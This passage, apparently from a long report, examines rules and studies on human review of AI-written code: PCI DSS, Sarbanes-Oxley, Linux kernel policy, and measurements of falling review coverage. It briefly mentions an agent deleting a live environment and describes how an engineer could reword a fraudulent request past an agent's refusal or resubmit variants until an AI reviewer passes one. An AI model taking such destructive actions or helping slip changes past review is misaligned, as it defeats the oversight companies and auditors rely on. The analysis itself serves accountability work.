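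Manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks, design it to address them, and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must check the security of third-party components, keep a list of the product's software components, test and review its security regularly, and fix vulnerabilities without delay. They generally have to provide this support for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024).

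The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). They cover severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. If the heating company learns at nine on a Monday morning that criminals are using a flaw to take over its controllers, it must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a fuller notification by nine on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month.

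Companies that break the main security or reporting duties can be fined up to €15 million or, if their worldwide annual turnover is above €600 million, up to 2.5% of that turnover. The fines apply only from December 2027, although the reporting duties already apply. Small companies won't face these fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The two laws also work together. Suppose that in 2028 the heating company sells a controller with a vulnerability it knows about, and a criminal uses the vulnerability to lock an owner's heating on and start a fire. If the owner shows that the controller didn't meet a security requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes it was defective. The criminal's involvement doesn't reduce what the company owes her.

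Neither law requires a person to read code. The directive has no rules on how to develop software, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires security reviews without specifying that a human does them. A company could try to satisfy the Act with automated reviews, though it would have to convince the authorities that they were effective. The company would still benefit from having someone who understands the code, because when attackers are exploiting a flaw, it has 72 hours to describe the problem and what it has done about it. That is easier if the engineer who approved the change also read it.

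## Rules that require a named person: payment cards, financial reporting and the Linux kernel

The EU's laws on defective and insecure software let companies decide who, or what, checks their code. Three other sets of rules are more specific about the role people must play. Companies that take card payments must meet an industry security standard called PCI DSS, companies listed on a US stock exchange must satisfy their auditors under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and contributors to the Linux kernel must sign for the code they submit. Of the three, only the kernel's policy requires a person to read every AI-written change, and that person can be the one who asked the agent to write it.

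### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that store, process or transmit card details. The large card companies set up the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard. They enforce it mainly through contracts with banks and shops. Its wording on code review dates from version 4.0, published in 2022, before today's coding agents. *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes* lists no change in v4.0.1 as an "Evolving Requirement", the category for new, modified or removed requirements.

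Requirement 6.2.3 covers software that a company writes for itself or has someone else write for it. The company must review this code for vulnerabilities before release and fix any it finds. According to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard, the review can use "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both", so an AI reviewer could do the whole review.

The payment card rule that mentions people, PCI DSS requirement 6.2.3.1, applies only to companies that review code manually. According to WithPCI's page on the requirement, the reviewer must be someone other than the "originating code author" and must know about secure coding and code review. Management must also review and approve the change before release. A person with formal responsibility for controlling releases counts as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code, according to The Art of Service's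 *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*.

Stanford University's *Custom application code change reviews policy*, which follows an older version of the standard, has no such condition. It requires "individuals" other than the author to review the code but also allows the review to be automatic, and the requirement makes little sense if a scanning tool does the review. The newer wording is clearer, but it oddly adds requirements when a person also reviews the code. The online shop from the earlier examples only has to meet 6.2.3 if it relies on an AI reviewer alone. If it adds a careful engineer, it also has to show that the engineer is independent and qualified and that a manager approved the result. The shop could perhaps avoid this by naming the automated review as its official one and treating the engineer's as an extra.

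The change-control rules apply however the company reviews its code. Under requirement 6.5.1, every change to a production system needs testing, a stated reason, a note of its effect on security, a way to recover if it fails, and documented approval by "authorized parties". Requirement 6.5.4 separates the roles of people who work on test systems and production systems, so that only reviewed and approved changes reach production. Small companies can use other safeguards if one person has to do both jobs.

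These rules cover more than code. If Kiro had deleted a live payment system instead of a page about cloud spending, 6.5.1 would have applied even though there was no diff to review. But 6.5.1 lets someone approve a change after reading only a description and the test results. The standard's guidance recommends that approvers have enough authority and knowledge to understand the change's impact, which requires much less knowledge than understanding its code.

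PCI DSS also lets a company replace most of the prescribed steps with its own if they achieve the same objective. For manual review, the objective is a process that "cannot be bypassed and is effective at discovering security vulnerabilities". A company that used its own steps would have trouble defending a year of four-second approvals. When a company follows the prescribed steps, an assessor mainly looks for evidence that the right people did the review, and approvals given without reading the code can provide that evidence.

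### Financial reporting

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Act requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to personally certify its financial reports. Managers must also assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls. The Act doesn't mention code review.

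Code matters in financial reporting because programs produce the figures. Suppose the online shop is listed in New York and counts a sale as revenue when the parcel leaves the warehouse. An agent rewrites part of the order system so that it counts the sale when the customer pays. If customers have paid for $3 million of goods that are still in the warehouse on the last day of the quarter, the shop overstates its revenue by $3 million. The change could be a mistake, or someone with a bonus tied to revenue could have asked for it.

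Auditors therefore want to know that nobody can change such a program alone. Most companies assess their controls against the COSO framework, a general guide that treats separation of duties as a basic protection against fraud and error. An auditor might take a list of the year's changes to the order system, pick 25, and ask for evidence that someone tested each one and someone other than the developer approved it. The auditor also checks who has permission to release code. If the hosting service blocks every unapproved merge, the auditor can instead test that setting and check who can switch it off.

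Sampling like this can easily miss problems. If 5% of the changes lacked proper approval, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵). The sample also wouldn't show whether approvers had properly reviewed the changes they approved.

A company can still pass with a missing approval if another check would catch the error. The shop's accountants may compare recorded revenue with warehouse records every month, which would reveal the $3 million error no matter who approved the code. Auditors call this a compensating control. Without one, the auditor may find a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that a serious misstatement would go undetected. The company has to tell investors about any material weakness. The Act therefore gives companies a strong reason to have a second person approve changes to financial systems, but much less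 reason to require this for help pages.

### When the invoker approves the agent's work

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make the revenue change, reads the diff and approves it. The record lists the agent as author and the engineer as approver. Whether this counts as separation of duties depends on the purpose of the rule.

If the same code handles card payments and the company reviews it manually, PCI DSS also applies. Human-written code then needs at least three people: an author, a reviewer and someone to approve the release. For AI-written code, the wording allows the "originating code author" to be either the agent or the person who invoked it. If it is the agent, that person can be the reviewer and two people are enough. Otherwise, the company still needs three. The stricter reading seems better, because people are a weak check on their own judgement.

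For financial reporting, the engineer who invokes an agent should almost certainly count as the author of the agent's change. Separation of duties makes fraud harder because the fraudster has to persuade or fool a colleague, who might refuse or report it. An agent is a much weaker obstacle. It may refuse an openly fraudulent request, but the engineer can describe the change as a harmless simplification, or start a new session and ask again. Adding a second agent as approver doesn't help much if the same engineer writes its instructions.

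GitHub took the stricter view when it launched its Copilot coding agent in May 2025. If a project requires approval for pull requests, someone other than the person who asked Copilot for the pull request must give the required approval. GitHub lets each project decide whether to require approval.

With other agents, whether an engineer needs a colleague's approval can depend on whose account opens the pull request. Many agents run on the engineer's own computer and open it under the engineer's name, and GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. If the agent has its own account, GitHub may treat the engineer who invoked it as an independent reviewer, even though the work is the same. A company that cares about separation of duties should record who invoked the agent for every change and not rely on account names.

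### Signing for a Linux patch

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone. Contributors send in patches, the kernel's equivalent of pull requests, mostly by email. Each patch has a "Signed-off-by" line naming the person who certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin. The project adopted the certificate in 2004, after the software company SCO claimed that Linux contained its code.

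The signer certifies that at least one of these is true:

- They wrote the code, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- It is based on earlier work that, as far as they know, has a suitable licence and that they have the right to submit.
- Someone else who certified one of these things gave it to them, and they haven't changed it.

They also accept that the record is public and permanent. They do not certify that the code works, so they could truthfully sign off a patch that crashes every machine it runs on.

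The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* partly fills that gap for AI-written code. Agents must not add the sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the origin of a patch. The human submitter has to review all the AI-generated code, check that its licence is compatible with the kernel's, and take full responsibility for it. An agent that finds a bug should try to reproduce it, then write and test a fix, but it must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

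The submitter is usually also the invoker, so this rule does not require independent review. A maintainer then decides whether to accept the patch and adds their own sign-off when passing it on. Software also assists with review. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and reports that the developer Jakub Kicinski has secured a budget for AI review. Several leading models examine each patch because different models are less likely to report the same nonexistent problem.

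### The label that most people left off

Linux kernel maintainers agreed in 2025 that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. In the resulting policy, released with Linux 7.0, the maintainers asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to AI-assisted patches.

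The "Assisted-by" line originally named the tool and the model. In July 2026, kernel developer Brauner (2026) shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming products gave their makers free advertising and gave maintainers almost no information. That month, another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to drop the line altogether because many people left it off and nobody had a clear use for the data.

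By October, only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the next release (about 10%) had the label, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Some contributors had never read the rule and others feared a backlash. The graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used AI. If AI had helped with even half of all the changes, it would have helped with about 44% of the unlabelled ones, so a maintainer could conclude very little from a missing label.

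The maintainers agreed on 8 October to drop the requirement, and the policy no longer includes it. They still want to know how people made their patches, and suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Pinchart (2026) had pointed out on the kernel's mailing list in July that a separate document still asks contributors to disclose their use of code-generation tools. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that this document was to stay unchanged. Contributors should therefore still disclose AI help, but the kernel's permanent change history won't record it in a standard way.

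A personal blog post, LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), complains that this will make it hard to tell whether AI wrote the code when serious defects appear. That is a fair point, but most people left the label off, so it was already poor evidence. Comparing defects in labelled and unlabelled patches would mostly have compared people who follow the documentation with people who don't.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks developers should understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. His own recent work shows why even kernel experts need other people to review their changes. He had Claude Code write a change that speeds up many processors reading the same file, along with its tests, and ran the benchmarks himself. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that after he submitted the change as ten patches, reviewers found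 a race condition he had missed, which is a bug that appears only when operations happen in a certain order.

### Projects that refuse AI-written code

QEMU, a program that imitates one type of computer on another, uses the same certificate as Linux, but in 2025 it adopted a policy of declining any contribution that its maintainers believe contains AI-generated code. The maintainers doubted that a contributor could honestly certify such code, because AI models learn from code under many different licences and the legal status of their output is unsettled. Gentoo, a Linux-based operating system, had banned AI-assisted contributions in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics.

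QEMU's argument is strong. If an agent reproduces forty lines from a program with an incompatible licence, the submitter probably won't recognise them, however carefully they read the patch. Their signature identifies who is responsible for the lines, but not where they came from. A ban would keep such code out if contributors obeyed it. But they can hide their use of AI from QEMU as easily as they could leave off the kernel's label, and a ban gives them more reason to hide it.

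The kernel's approach also carries a different copyright risk. The kernel's licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code, and this is enforceable only because people own the copyright in the code. LPAR argues that purely AI-generated material has no copyright in the US, so hiding which parts AI wrote would make the GPL unenforceable on Linux. This seems to go too far, because the official guidance the post quotes covers what applicants must declare when they register a copyright, and a company that copied the whole kernel would also copy decades of human-written code. The argument is more convincing for a single driver that an agent wrote almost entirely, because a company could copy just that driver.

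Some projects restrict AI contributions mainly to protect their reviewers. One kernel reviewer gave up memory-management duties because of the time lost to low-quality AI patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. Requiring a person to answer for each patch doesn't prevent this loss of time, since one person can put their name on many bad patches in an afternoon.

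Outright bans on AI contributions appear to be rare in open-source projects, although Posch writes that most projects have banned or heavily restricted such contributions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Only 118 had a policy on AI, and 78% of those allowed it, so at most about 26 of the 1,000 had a written ban. About three quarters of the policies required human involvement.

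### What reviewers want before they start reading

Rahman and colleagues also asked reviewers how they treat pull requests that seem to be mostly AI-written. They recruited people from projects with known agent activity, from other established open-source projects and through LinkedIn, and analysed 239 responses from 31 countries. Nearly four fifths of respondents had reviewed at least ten such pull requests.

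The survey asked how likely people were to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated tests passed. Each respondent answered for human-written changes and then for AI-written ones. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Minor cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Restructuring that shouldn't change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
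| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security or authentication | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Almost nobody would accept a security change without an explanation, whoever wrote it. The gap between human-written and agent-written changes was much larger for restructuring, probably because tests rarely prove that nothing else has changed. A reviewer has to rely partly on the author's understanding of the code, and may doubt that anyone understands it if an agent wrote it.

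The real gaps are probably smaller than those in the table. The question about AI-written changes always came second and put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation, and Rahman and colleagues treat the differences as upper limits. The respondents also chose to take part and reported their own behaviour, and they may be less strict in practice when busy.

Many respondents decide whether a change deserves attention before they read it closely. Two thirds want the tests to pass first, 57% want a clear description, and about 42% look for evidence that a known person will maintain the code. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, chosen by 65%. Missing tests and very large changes that the contributor hadn't broken down came next, at 51% each. Only 19% said they applied the same entry criteria regardless of who wrote the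 code.

Treating AI-written work more strictly could be unfair to newcomers, who have no reputation yet. Most respondents didn't want to shut them out. When they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output with little thought, 56% would ask for a demonstration of understanding before reviewing it, and only 13% would close a pull request that looked like unedited AI output. A professional reply to the first comments impressed reviewers far more than an active GitHub profile.

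The written answers suggest that many reviewers think a review is fair when the contributor has put in effort too. They are glad to teach someone who has worked on a change, but they resent spending an hour checking something that took the sender ten minutes. Some now give short checklists instead of explanations when a contribution looks like unedited AI output. This saves time, but projects could lose future maintainers, because review is one of the ways newcomers learn how a project works. A smaller group thought that only the quality of the code should matter.

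Respondents also wanted clearer rules about who is accountable. Some proposed sending changes that affect permissions or passwords to the person responsible for that part of the system. Others wanted evidence suited to the risk, such as a plan for reversing a database change. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a contributor doesn't explain, test or take responsibility for a change. A company could meet the PCI DSS rules and pass its audit but still leave its reviewers with a lot of this work.

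### How far an automated reviewer could go

If nobody changed the wording of these rules, software could already meet more of them than many companies probably assume.

| Rule | What it requires | Could software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 6.2.3 | Review for vulnerabilities before release | Yes |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 | Independent reviewer and management approval, if review is manual | The rule doesn't apply to automated review |
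| PCI DSS 6.5.1 | Approval by "authorized parties" | Arguably, but an assessor would probably expect a person |
| Sarbanes-Oxley: financial reports | Certification by the chief executive and finance chief | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley: code changes | Effective controls, which auditors usually take to include separation of duties | Possibly, if the auditor accepts it |
| Linux: sign-off | Certification of origin and licence by a human | No |
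| Linux: AI-written code | Review by the human submitter | No |

Code changes under Sarbanes-Oxley are the most uncertain case. An AI reviewer could be a real check if a separate team ran it and the engineers couldn't change its instructions or override it. It would also read every line, which a tired colleague may not. But a dishonest engineer can submit slightly different versions of a change until one passes. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 88% of the time. A colleague would become suspicious long before the twentieth attempt. An auditor who accepted an AI reviewer should therefore also want it to report repeated attempts to a person.

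Under the payment card rules, a company could have software do all the code review and keep a person only to approve the release. That might be an improvement if its reviewers were overloaded, because the approver could concentrate on whether it is a safe time to make the change and how to reverse it. But the company would lose any knowledge its reviewers had that wasn't built into the software.

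The kernel's policy allows the least automation, but it is hard to enforce. A submitter could have five AI models review a patch, read only their verdicts, and sign. The maintainers would probably not find out unless one of them asked a question about the code that the submitter couldn't answer.

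## What happened to review when one company doubled its output

A company can require a person to approve every change and still leave that person too little time to read each one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how review changed at a company that set out to double its output with AI and did so within a year. People still approved most changes, but the share with at least one human comment fell by almost half.

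The company, which the researchers don't name, sells an online customer support platform to other businesses. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis.

### A target of twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer emailed its engineers a goal of doubling productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company was unusually well placed to reach this target because it was already keen on AI and paid for coding tools without limiting their use. The chief technology officer and his colleagues therefore treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

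The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the email. The increase was slightly larger, at 2.31 times, by the company's own measure.

The engineers wrote more code, and they don't seem to have doubled their pull requests by cutting the work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers also worked slightly more days, which explains at most a fifth of the increase. None of this proves that the extra code was useful.

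To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools. They didn't compare users with non-users because the early adopters were already much more productive. Output might also have risen without AI, so the researchers adjusted for the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. For example, a developer might go from 20 pull requests a month to 28 after adopting AI, a rise of 40%, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. The estimated effect of AI would then be 1.4 ÷ 1.1, or a gain of about 27%.

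By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, for a combined gain of about 46% by April 2026. Much of the remaining increase came in early 2026 among users and non-users alike, so the method can't show whether AI caused it. Better models may have helped everyone, or the whole company may have been working harder to meet the deadline. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

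Even the lower figure is uncertain. The comparison assumes that the output of developers who adopted AI would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues', which would be wrong if people tended to adopt it just as they decided to work harder. Two stricter versions of the method put the average gain from adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither rules out zero by the usual statistical standard. He and colleagues argue, reasonably, that these versions understate a gain that grows with use. Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever caused it.

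### Three times the changes, one and a half times the reviewers

The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold, because it had more active developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers increased 1.5-fold, so each had about 2.1 times as many pull requests to review. Because the average pull request also got about a sixth longer, each reviewer had roughly 2.4 times as many lines to read.

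The number of reviewers grew about as fast as the number of developers, but each reviewer's load doubled because each developer was producing twice as much. The same thing will happen wherever engineers review one another's work, unless they spend more time on review or skip some of it. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that automated tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share with only silent approval stayed at about half.

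These percentages don't show the full change, because the total also tripled. The table starts with 100 pull requests from before the increase and applies the later percentages to the corresponding 310 afterward. The numbers are approximate because the percentages and the growth in volume may not start from the same month.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
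| Silent human approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review, with or without a human one | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, and substantive reviews rose by two thirds. But there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so substantive reviews per person rose only about 11%, while silent approvals per person almost doubled. The typical reviewer in the company's records commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. It looks as if each person had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and the extra changes got either a silent approval or no human review.

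Pull requests with no human review increased about ninefold. Whether this was dangerous depends on what they changed, and He and colleagues don't break them down by risk. The company may have made a sensible choice if the 99 unreviewed pull requests were mostly help text and test repairs, but if they included changes to who can read customers' messages, it took a serious risk to save a few minutes of an engineer's time. The researchers recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review and keep track of which code people no longer read.

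The fall in substantive reviews may also be less bad than it looks, because even a careful human has less to write when an automated reviewer has already pointed out a missing test.

### Why the review figures don't show what caused the change

The estimate of AI's effect on output relies on developers having started using AI at different times, so there was always someone to compare them with. Review has no such comparison, because automated review spread across the whole company at around the time of the email. After June 2025 it covered 82% of pull requests, whether or not the author was using AI that month. The review trends therefore only describe one company over time.

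Several things changed at that company at once. Managers set the target, engineers took up Claude Code, and the company brought in AI reviewers. Later it began letting software approve some changes. Human coverage might have fallen because reviewers were overwhelmed, or because managers had decided that the new tools were good enough to replace human reviewers. The first explanation fits the doubled load better, but both could be true. A company could test these explanations by introducing automated review in half of its teams first and comparing them with the rest.

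He and his colleagues also compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. People were about equally likely to review both kinds, and they left about 9% more comments on the AI-written ones. Reviewers therefore seem more likely to have given less attention to all code than to have neglected only the AI-written code, especially since about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label by the end.

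The AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time was probably spent waiting, as one would expect when reviewers have a backlog. The changes labeled as AI-written might also have been harder, which would make them take longer.

Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first saved change to the merge at the worst point in 2025. That figure later fell because fewer changes had to wait for a substantive review. Changes that did get one were still slower in 2026 than before the increase in output. The slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours before the increase, 114 at the peak, and about 73 in 2026.

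### What a revert rate misses

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, even though fewer careful reviews should let more defects through. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because engineers would have been reverting the new code often if a large part of it had been obviously broken.

A steady revert rate is weak evidence about anything subtler. Even at a steady rate, the number of reverts grows with the number of pull requests. If 2% of 1,000 monthly pull requests are reverts, there are 20 of them, and at 3,100 pull requests there are 62. A change that stops a customer from logging in does that customer the same harm however many other changes worked.

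The measure also counts pull requests that revert earlier changes, but it doesn't trace which changes they reverted. AI-labelled pull requests were about seven percentage points less likely to be reverts than comparable ones. This difference mostly reflects that engineers don't usually ask an agent to write a revert, and it doesn't measure how often they had to revert AI-written code.

Engineers can also repair a bad change by adding a fix, which is more attractive when an agent can write the fix in two minutes. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. The extra fixes might be for old bugs nobody had time for, or new bugs in AI-written code. Without the company's bug tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell which.

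The researchers did check whether authors had to fix their own AI-written code. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, its author was about five percentage points more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase. The author was also about five points more likely to open a new feature there, so people who merge AI-written code seem to be busier in general. The check misses fixes by anyone else, and bugs that take longer than two weeks to appear, the longest period the researchers looked at. The defect behind Microsoft's email outage ran for over three months before it caused trouble, and CrowdStrike's mismatch ran for five months.

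Some harms never lead to a revert. A change that leaves invoices readable by strangers through the phone app won't be reverted if nobody notices the problem. If an agent deletes a live environment, there is no pull request to revert. A revert rate also doesn't measure duplicated rules that will make later changes harder, or how many people still understand the code.

For critical changes, the biggest problem with relying on the revert rate is that disasters are rare. Suppose weaker review doubles the chance that a change causes one, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 25,000. Among 100,000 pull requests, there would be four disasters instead of two. If the company normally reverts 2,000 of those changes, it would now revert about 2,002, and nobody would notice the difference in the revert rate. A company can therefore have a healthy revert rate while losing the protection it kept human approval for.

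*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) comes closer to counting defects. It compares how often merged pull requests introduced bugs in popular Python projects, using 2,275 by agents and 2,275 by people. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less so, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is more reassuring than a revert rate, but people mostly gave the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, so it may be weak evidence of how agents do on the changes that matter most.

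### How often people review agents' work in public

One company's records can't show what is typical, and few other companies have shared theirs in this way. Researchers have much more data on public GitHub projects, but they disagree about whether people review agents' work there.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, AI tools alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 40.34%, but its counts, 4,034 out of 12,975, come to 31.09%.) A person visibly took part in only 16% of all the pull requests.

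In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. The low overall figure therefore has much more to do with which projects were using agents than with how a given project treats agents' pull requests.

Duma and colleagues also had to count a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments, even if someone had silently approved it. About half of all pull requests at the company that doubled its output had only a silent approval from a person, which this measure would have missed.

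About 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on human-written pull requests. Counting comments can't distinguish someone who read the code closely before typing "fix this" from someone who only saw that a test had failed.

Reviews by AI tools alone seem to be a poor substitute for human review, at least in data from 2025. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 45% of pull requests on which only AI tools had commented, compared with 68% where only people had. They also judged most of the tools' comments on the abandoned pull requests to be noise. But people usually comment on changes they want, so a lack of human comments may just mean that nobody was interested. The result doesn't show that the tools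 missed defects, and the data are too old to reveal much about current tools.

### The same data with opposite conclusions

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that people were merging less and less of agents' work without review. By February 2026, the unreviewed share in the 2,860 public projects they traced was about 12%, slightly below the rate for human work. Projects also seemed to choose which changes to review. Among those that merged some of the agents' work unreviewed, 69% of changes to tests went in without review, compared with 25% of bug fixes.

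Agents' pull requests still merged faster than humans', but both slowed down. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026 for agents' pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for humans'. Reviewers might have become more careful, or they might have had more pull requests waiting.

Whether anyone independent was checking the agents' work depends on how one counts the invoker. These are the average shares of a project's merged pull requests over the whole period:

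| Who reviewed it | Agent-authored | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the invoker or author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agents' pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author and the invoker is a reviewer, the last three rows count for agents, and the share is 65.5%. The human figure is 48%, so agents' work looks better checked. If the invoker is the author and the agent is a tool, only the last two rows count, and the agents' share drops to 25.4%, about half the human figure.

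The second calculation is better for critical changes, as it is for fraud and payment systems. In the invoice example, an invoker who didn't think of the phone app when writing the request probably wouldn't think of it when reading the diff.

In the table, agents' rate of unreviewed merges is 34.5%, although the rate had fallen to 12% by the end. The table's figure is higher because it averages in the early months and gives a project with ten pull requests the same weight as one with ten thousand.

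### AI developers' own projects

The public code of AI developers is probably closer to work inside the leading laboratories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) mainly proposes a way to test engineers' understanding, but it also examines 2,135 public codebases from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

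People other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no detectable AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by number of regular contributors instead of number of pull requests, so it may come from a few projects where few people produce a great many pull requests.

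Review was much rarer for the 42 accounts that the researchers call fleet operators, which use automation to submit changes in bulk. Each had at least 300 merged pull requests in at least one quarter, or more than three a day. People reviewed about half of their work in early 2024 and less than 30% at the lowest point in the later period. In projects that were active throughout, the rate was about 40%, so part of the fall came from newer projects. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone, so some may have been running ordinary scripts instead of AI agents. Still, a person who merges several agent-written changes a day will struggle to find colleagues willing to read them all.

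Reviewers commented less even where review coverage held steady. They left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes not identified as AI-assisted. Some of the latter were surely AI-assisted too, because many tools leave no trace, which may be why the two figures are close.

Each line gets less attention, but a fall this large could happen without reviewers becoming lazier. The typical regular contributor was submitting 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. If reviewers kept writing the same number of comments, the rate per thousand lines would fall to 1 ÷ 2.83, or about 35% of what it was. This comparison is rough because it involves different groups of people, but it fits the company that doubled its output, where the typical reviewer commented about as often as before.

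### Why the studies disagree

The findings differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. Duma and colleagues included pull requests that were never merged, and an unwanted change that sits unread for months does no harm to users. Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged pull requests, which are more relevant to safety. Bodkin and colleagues excluded authors' reviews of their own pull requests, while the Carnegie Mellon figures could include them.

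The 61% figure from Duma and colleagues is also too old to show what projects do now. They used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests that runs only to mid-2025, when people were still trying agents out and often merged the results themselves within minutes. The rate of unreviewed merges fell after that.

It is harder to explain why human coverage rose in public projects while it fell at the company. Part of the reason may be that the company had people reviewing nearly everything before it tripled the volume, whereas the public projects had been merging agents' experiments unread and gradually brought them into their normal process. Public maintainers can also protect their standards by leaving a stranger's pull request unmerged for a month, since the stranger has no power over them. A company that has told its engineers to merge twice as much can't let the queue grow for long.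 By early 2026, about 32% of the company's pull requests had no human review, compared with 12% of agents' merged work in public projects.

### Do reviewers grow laxer with practice?

All these figures could stay constant while the reviews got worse. A reviewer who has approved fifty good changes from an agent may read the fifty-first less carefully, an effect researchers call habituation.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. (Both figures are low because many reviews on GitHub are comments without a verdict.) Just over half of the reviewers approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often, and the rest didn't change.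 Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the number of comments attached to particular lines fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

In the same projects, approvals of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' work rose, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes weren't getting smaller either, which would have made them easier to approve.

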